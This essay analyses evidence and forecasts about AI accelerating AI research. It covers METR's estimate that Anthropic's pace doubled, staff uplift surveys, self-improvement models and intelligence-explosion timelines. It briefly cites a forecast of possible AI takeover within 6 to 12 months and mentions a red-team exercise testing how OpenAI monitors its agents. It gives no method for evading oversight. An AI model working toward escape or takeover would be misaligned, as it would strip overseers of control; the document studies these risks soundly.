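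| Speed-up of software progress | ρ = 0 (Cotra's assumption) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 4.5× | 6× | Out of reach |
| 2.5× | 6× | 8× | 14× | Out of reach |
| 3× | 9× | 12× | 42× | Out of reach |

At a ρ of −1, no amount of labour can double the speed of software progress. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, computing power can't limit progress that tightly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise says the finding rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he has seen economists endorse. The finding doesn't rule out a limit that starts to matter a little later. With a ρ of −0.5, for example, software progress could already be 3 times as fast and still never exceed 4 times.

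### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff say that the company's best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. But her method could have produced any estimate from about 3 to more than 25, so it would also have been consistent with many other figures from the staff.

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It also differs from what Cotra calculated, because how fast someone does the tasks they are working on isn't the same as how valuable the work is.

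In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would be a 6- to 8-fold gain in value. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's examples are exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up, which are useful but were presumably not the most urgent work.

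In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to estimate how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to check claims that AI has multiplied productivity. If the fourfold claim were true, Anthropic should be just as happy to have no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. This is a good test because people have to count the parts of the job that AI doesn't help with.

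People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an experiment with software developers in early 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer when developers used AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). METR believes AI probably does speed developers up now, but its attempt to repeat the experiment produced only very weak evidence. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

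Self-reports are just as weak as evidence when they suggest that AI is not speeding up research much. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

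In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that AI coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's productivity, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree.

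Counting discoveries would avoid many of these problems, because it relies on results rather than impressions. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. But AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so public records could miss the discoveries that speed up AI.

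### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI research that has sped up doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when it would. The paper calls acceleration self-sustaining if it continues even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. To get the strength of a loop with several links, the model multiplies their elasticities together. Progress then accelerates by itself if

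a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery, b is their effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery. The total plays the same role as the exponent r in the standard model of an intelligence explosion, so the threshold is again 1.

If a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 1.2, the total is 0.9, so progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Because b and c are multiplied, a very low value of either is enough to stop the loop. If models became much more capable but every new idea still had to wait for an experiment, c would drop towards zero, and a large b wouldn't help.

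Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might keep getting better at improving AI while progressing much more slowly at the tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. This is another reason to be careful with an index made of well-specified tasks.

For a rough calibration, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles every 8 points at that rate, compared with every 5 points at 15%.

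That would make the loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself now, but the gain per point has been rising, and the paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration also depends on the kind of self-report that METR considers weak evidence.

METR's assessment, published less than two months after this version of the paper, doesn't directly test the condition. Anthropic was hiring people and adding chips throughout, so its progress could have sped up even with a total below 1. The estimate of 1.9 also compares two periods. It is evidence that the pace rose between them, but showing that the pace keeps rising would take more evidence.

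The finding suggests that 9% may be too low. If the labour uplift really is 10, it would meet the 15% threshold as long as the accompanying rise in the index was no more than about 16 points. An uplift of 4 would meet it only if the rise was no more than 10 points. But the conclusion then depends on the size of the uplift, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure well.

Davidson now thinks the first link in the loop, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. The second, from more labour to more effective research, also looks stronger, though scarce computing power could still weaken it later. The third, from more research to more capable AI, looks a little stronger. He adds that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of the third link's strength, because something must have made progress faster.

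He concludes that accelerating progress after full automation has become more likely but "could go either way". This seems about right. The doubling is good evidence that AI already speeds up research a great deal, but much weaker evidence about whether each improvement will lead to a bigger one.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

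In a filing before selling shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. From her reading of METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate that the current pace is about twice its baseline makes this likely but not certain. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, whereas METR's baseline is a nineteen-month period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The current pace would be less than double a faster baseline.

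Anthropic was more cautious in its public risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary, Anthropic reported that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in this judgement because its models were getting close to full marks on its most concrete tests, which left little room to measure further improvement.

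Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

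In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement could come from comparing different quantities. The risk report's figure is a progress multiplier, whereas the policy's threshold compares the present pace with a past one. METR estimates that the pace has doubled but that the multiplier is only 1.7. If so, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI hasn't yet doubled the speed of its research.

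### Other companies

Much less is known about other companies. Barrett (2026) reported in September, in *AI is now building its own successor*, that two leading AI companies had disclosed within the same week that AI is doing more and more of the work of building its next version. OpenAI has published some data on how its models affect its research, which METR's note describes as useful. METR and Redwood Research also ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but it tested how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents, not how much the agents speed up its work.

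METR got its figure of 1.4 by adding other developers' models to the analysis, and both of its explanations for the figure concern how Anthropic's models score on benchmarks. The figure is therefore not an estimate for the rest of the industry. Other companies might be speeding up more or less than Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most and that companies could share without revealing much: how fast algorithms are improving inside each company, how it divides its research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic showed METR estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, then removed them from the published assessment.

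## Why forecasts of the speed-up disagree and have missed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, updated its forecasts of AI progress. Less than three months later, the group concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues then found that, under their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group.

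The AI 2027 team had already revised its forecasts in both directions. When AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another member of the team, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed. At the end of 2025, the team built a new model that put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one had. Kokotajlo then moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

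Actual progress also went from behind the AI 2027 scenario to ahead of it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At that time, they estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, if METR is right, that contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

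### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates one leading AI company and follows its effective compute through three stages.

The company first has to automate coding, a milestone it reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the effective compute needed for this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues later saw two large weaknesses in this method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards.

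In August, they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 to get the part that AI adds, estimate how long that part takes to double, and extend the trend. An uplift of 3 would become 5 after one doubling and 9 after two.

The trend in effective compute can also change during a simulation. Growth in chips and staff may slow as the company runs out of money, electricity or people to hire, while research speeds up as AI automates more of the coding.

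Once AI does all the coding, the company can run experiments as fast as its chips allow. Further gains then depend mostly on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste. At that point, the company would choose AI alone over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

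In the last stage, AI improves its own research taste. Progress accelerates if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's parameters from the end of 2025, better taste alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of simulations. Some simulations went from human-level research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration faded until the company got more chips.

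The group runs the model many times with different parameter values. Some values come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

### The forecasts of 10 November 2026

After the miss, Lifland and colleagues forecast the date of the superhuman AI researcher, the milestone at the end of the second stage, in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of progress in a straight line and see when research taste is high enough | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
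| Continue the growth in labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
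| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The close agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's reports about itself, or both. An error in those sources would affect several of the methods at once.

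The earliest date is also the hardest to trust. Filtering discards more than 96% of the simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters, and most of the rest happened to get extreme values. This is a sensible way to correct wrong parameters, but if the model's structure is wrong, simulations that match November 2026 for the wrong reasons may be badly wrong about later dates. The filtered forecast also moves later when the simulations have to match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

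A surprising measurement may also be wrong. Suppose 4%, the model's figure, was a fair estimate of the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more before METR's report. To raise that chance to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely in a world with such a speed-up as in a world without one. The report is weaker evidence than that, because METR would not be surprised if the overall pace had risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen by a factor of 1.06 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. AI could therefore be making progress anywhere from 1.2 (1.3/1.06) to 2.1 (3/1.4) times as fast.

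But 4% was probably not a fair starting point, because it left out the chance that the model itself was wrong. Someone who had allowed for that would have found the report less surprising and changed their forecast less.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's parameter values and structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates for the error is how the model treats coding AI that is close to full automation. Davidson similarly suggests that AI might be helping more with coding than he expected, or might be better at the rest of the research.

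### Earlier misses

The most influential forecast of the early 2020s went wrong because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. In 2023, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now looks rather late. The two forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%.

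Over five years, annual growth of 30% multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra took her number mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task, which is a small part of the field.

Her next documented miss became clear within weeks rather than years. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and she concluded in March that her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been barely better than January's best model or already above her 15-to-40-hour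 range.

These forecasts were all too slow, but others have been too fast. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research at Interconnects, recalls in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that people loudly warned in 2023 and 2024 of AI risks that did not arrive when predicted.

### Forecasts of speed side by side

Writers have forecast the speed-up for more than a decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted possible takeoffs by how long they would last. Both wrote before large language models existed, so they could only reason about growth in general.

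In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were sceptical, arguing that most of AI's value would come from automating work across the whole economy rather than from automating research. In a small pilot study that same year, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029.

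METR's assessment prompted several new forecasts in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher once known for arguing that takeoff would be slow, gave his in talks and an interview, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

| Forecast | Year | What it measures | Forecast value |
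|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2013 (history) | Speed of takeoff | Fast, with no single figure |
| Bostrom | 2014 (history) | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days if fast, months to years if moderate |
| Davidson | 2023 (history) | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | Median 2.9 years (80% range: 0.8 to 12.5) |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 (history) | Progress multiplier for algorithms at four milestones | 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, 2,000 for general superintelligence |
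| Erdil and Barnett | 2025 | Where AI's value will come from | Mostly broad automation, with no multiplier |
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | Chance of progress at 3 times the 2018–2024 pace by 2029 | Median expert 20%, median superforecaster 8% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Time until AI might take over | Possibly 6 to 12 months |
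| Patel | November 2026 | Date when AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

Hardly any two rows measure the same thing. AI 2027 gives speeds relative to unaided humans at the same moment, Bostrom and Davidson give durations, and the newest forecasts mostly give dates. Turning a date into a speed requires knowing how far AI still has to go, which nobody can measure well. Two people could both expect superintelligence in 2029, one because they expect progress to be ten times as fast and the other because they think only three more years of ordinary progress are needed.

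Mowshowitz lists several events that a timeline might refer to, including AI taking over AI research, AI changing the physical world, and humans losing the ability to change course. These could be years apart. METR notes that people define even "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion.

The pilot study is easier to compare with recent evidence because its question specifies a speed and a baseline. Anthropic may now be improving its models at more than three times its pace before April 2024. But to meet METR's definition of a speed-up, the industry would have to sustain such a pace for two years. The definition is also based on effective compute, which is not what the benchmark index measures. Still, the superforecasters' 8% now looks too low.

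### Small differences near a threshold

In most models of an intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether one quantity is just above or just below a threshold. Suppose effective compute takes 100 days to double and can double 40 more times. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, all 40 take 4.8 years, and the last takes two weeks. If each takes 5% longer, all 40 take 33 years, and the last takes 22 months.

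After two doublings, the two paths are only ten days apart. Under the rule in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with their median for the gain from extra labour, these cases correspond to returns to research of about 1.3 and 0.8, both well inside their plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. People can therefore agree on almost everything and still make very different forecasts for the decade.

In the AI Futures Model, too, the time from automated coding to superintelligence depends heavily on how much research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. At the end of 2025, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters took five years to cover that interval, but Lifland's own median estimate was two years. Lifland thought the model left out several things that would speed up progress, such as AI that improves hardware.

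Modest changes to a forecast's inputs can move its date by more than a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. If ten doublings remained, that change would move the forecast date for automated coding 15 months earlier. He also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each moves the date about six months earlier still.

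### Curves that agree today and part later

Better measurements would narrow these ranges, but even perfect measurements of the past can't show what happens next unless somebody assumes a form for the curve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the speed of AI progress was exactly 1 in October 2025 and exactly 2 a year later. Here are four curves that pass through both points, where t is the number of years since October 2025:

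| Form | Speed | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 + t | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4 | 4/(1 + 3^(1−t)) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Singular | 1/(1 − t/2) | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Infinite | None |

In April 2026, the four speeds lie between 1.3 and 1.5, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to tell them apart. A year later, the singular curve would stand out. But the straight line and the S-curve would still look the same in October 2027, even though only the S-curve has a ceiling.

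Real data can also give different dates depending on the curve used to extend them. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share rose from 1% to 26%, exponential growth would take it to 100% in November 2026, and linear growth would take it there 15 months later, in February 2028. An S-curve, which suits a share better because a share can't exceed 100%, would reach 99% around June 2027.

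METR's graph of Anthropic's models can also be read in several ways. In comments on LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it with different trend lines. One version, which fits the data quite well, has a jump when the first Claude Mythos model appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump could come from a one-off change, such as a bigger model, so it might not happen again. A forecast based on this version would therefore show slower progress than one that treats the whole rise as a new trend.

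Cotra reads METR's result the opposite way. If each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation of the result leads to superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends largely on that assumption, which METR's result can't confirm because METR measured only one increase in speed.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a general version of this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), before any of these data existed. He argues that the case for machines rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that nobody has properly supported. Evidence has since accumulated that AI speeds up AI research, but the assumption about the long-run form of growth still has about as little support as it had in 2024.

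### Little data, and missing ideas

The evidence about the present is thin as well. METR's main public graph shows one company's models, and its most informative evidence is secret. METR's time-horizon estimates are becoming less precise because the best models now complete most of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to distinguish between them. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This is happening just as those abilities start to matter most.

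Forecasting models also leave out things their builders know about. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data properly would probably make progress a little slower. He set his own median for automated coding at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030, partly for this reason but mainly because he thought the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found. If METR is right, the mistakes that mattered made the model's date too late.

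New methods are harder to allow for, because forecasts use parameters estimated from research that relied on older methods. Kokotajlo named two abilities that current AI systems might still lack: learning continually from experience, as people do at work, and learning from little data. If one of these requires an invention, that invention could cause a sudden jump that no trend predicts, as reasoning models already have. If the invention takes decades, the trends might flatten instead.

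### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Before METR's assessment came out, the futurist Ramez Naam made the most detailed recent case for scepticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that improvements get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and better AI may only offset the growing difficulty.

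Other estimates of the shortfall are much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration put the gain from each point of capability at 9%, compared with the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. Both estimates rely on poor data about how much AI helps researchers, so the gap between them reflects the quality of the data more than the strength of the loop.

Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate of a doubled pace has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic, although a single doubling doesn't show runaway acceleration. Davidson points out that automating AI research would bring a large speed-up even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterwards.

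Naam's second argument uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in this data with estimates based on METR's tests. For the same models, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the scenario in AI 2027 is more than 110 times too high. By Naam's calculation, the scenario implies that the best models in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes.

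A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 takes 20 months to make up. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore more important. The evidence for it is that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If this continues, the delay would be much longer than 20 months, but four months is a short period to judge from.

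He also responds to several objections. One is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which nobody can check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Another is that some real tasks are impossible, which could badly distort an 80% success rate. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks people give to AI, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A person might also score poorly on this measure, so the fairest comparison would be with human colleagues given the same instructions.

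### Doubts about the 2027 forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of human bottlenecks came up earlier, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he was much more doubtful.

He thinks computing power for experiments explains a good part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast if compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate.

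Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. In the same model, AI would have to make researchers think and work about 7 times as fast for progress to be 1.6 times as fast. If it did, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

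The survey probably understates the total effect, because it compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

Tadepalli's two explanations also don't fully account for METR's central estimate that the pace doubled. If extra computing power made progress 1.24 times as fast and the effects multiply, a factor of 1.6 is left for AI and everything else, which is the factor that requires the sevenfold uplift he finds implausible. His explanations fit much better if progress became only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included other developers' models. That leaves a factor of about 1.13, close to what the OpenAI survey implies. Tadepalli's account is therefore easier to accept if METR overestimated the acceleration as well as AI's share of it.

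Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI were already the main driver of progress, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that the gap in internal models may still exist.

Tadepalli also separates forecasts of superhuman AI research from forecasts of superhuman ability in other fields, which the AI Futures Model ties together. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data to become superhuman at law, medicine or management, and METR's assessment covers only AI research. More broadly, Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to make research much easier and progress rapid for a year or more, but doesn't expect this to lead to a fast takeoff.

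Patel gives a reason to expect AI research to be easier to automate than other work. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, the skill mathematicians value most. AI companies care less about new theory. They want methods that make training more efficient, which they can test by experiment. Patel therefore thinks that persistently trying huge numbers of existing ideas would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

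This argument is persuasive for small improvements that a cheap experiment can confirm, but less so for ideas that work only in the largest models, where tests are expensive. A reader objected that AI looked nothing like this in ordinary work. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had long argued that AI's limited ability to learn makes it less productive. His forecast for research doesn't require that today's models can do every office job.

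### What new data would settle

AI companies could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing what they already know. Anthropic could report how fast its computing power for experiments has grown, which would test Tadepalli's main alternative. It could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about what they would give up to keep their AI. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the length of real tasks its AI completes, as OpenAI has done. Naam also calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and proposes that companies compete to be the most transparent.

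Some forecasts can be tested simply by waiting. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below one half, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed down. If nothing close exists by then, that would count against both forecasts, but much more heavily against the first.

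Whether scarce computing power will limit the speed-up is harder to test in advance, and METR's result can't rule out a limit that starts to matter later. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling the speed of software progress takes 4 times the labour if speed has no ceiling, and 4.5 times if the ceiling is 32 times the starting speed. No survey of researchers could detect that difference. It would become obvious only after AI labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold, when much of an intelligence explosion could already be over.

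Davidson notes that much of the progress in algorithms may depend on training ever larger models. A company could test this by holding the size of its training runs fixed for a year and measuring how much its algorithms still improved. Leading companies are unlikely to do this while their rivals keep increasing the size of their own runs.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth is singular depends on what happens over infinitely many cycles, so no amount of data would settle it. A government only needs to know how fast progress could become over the next year or two, but the four curves in the table disagree about that by far more than any measurement error.
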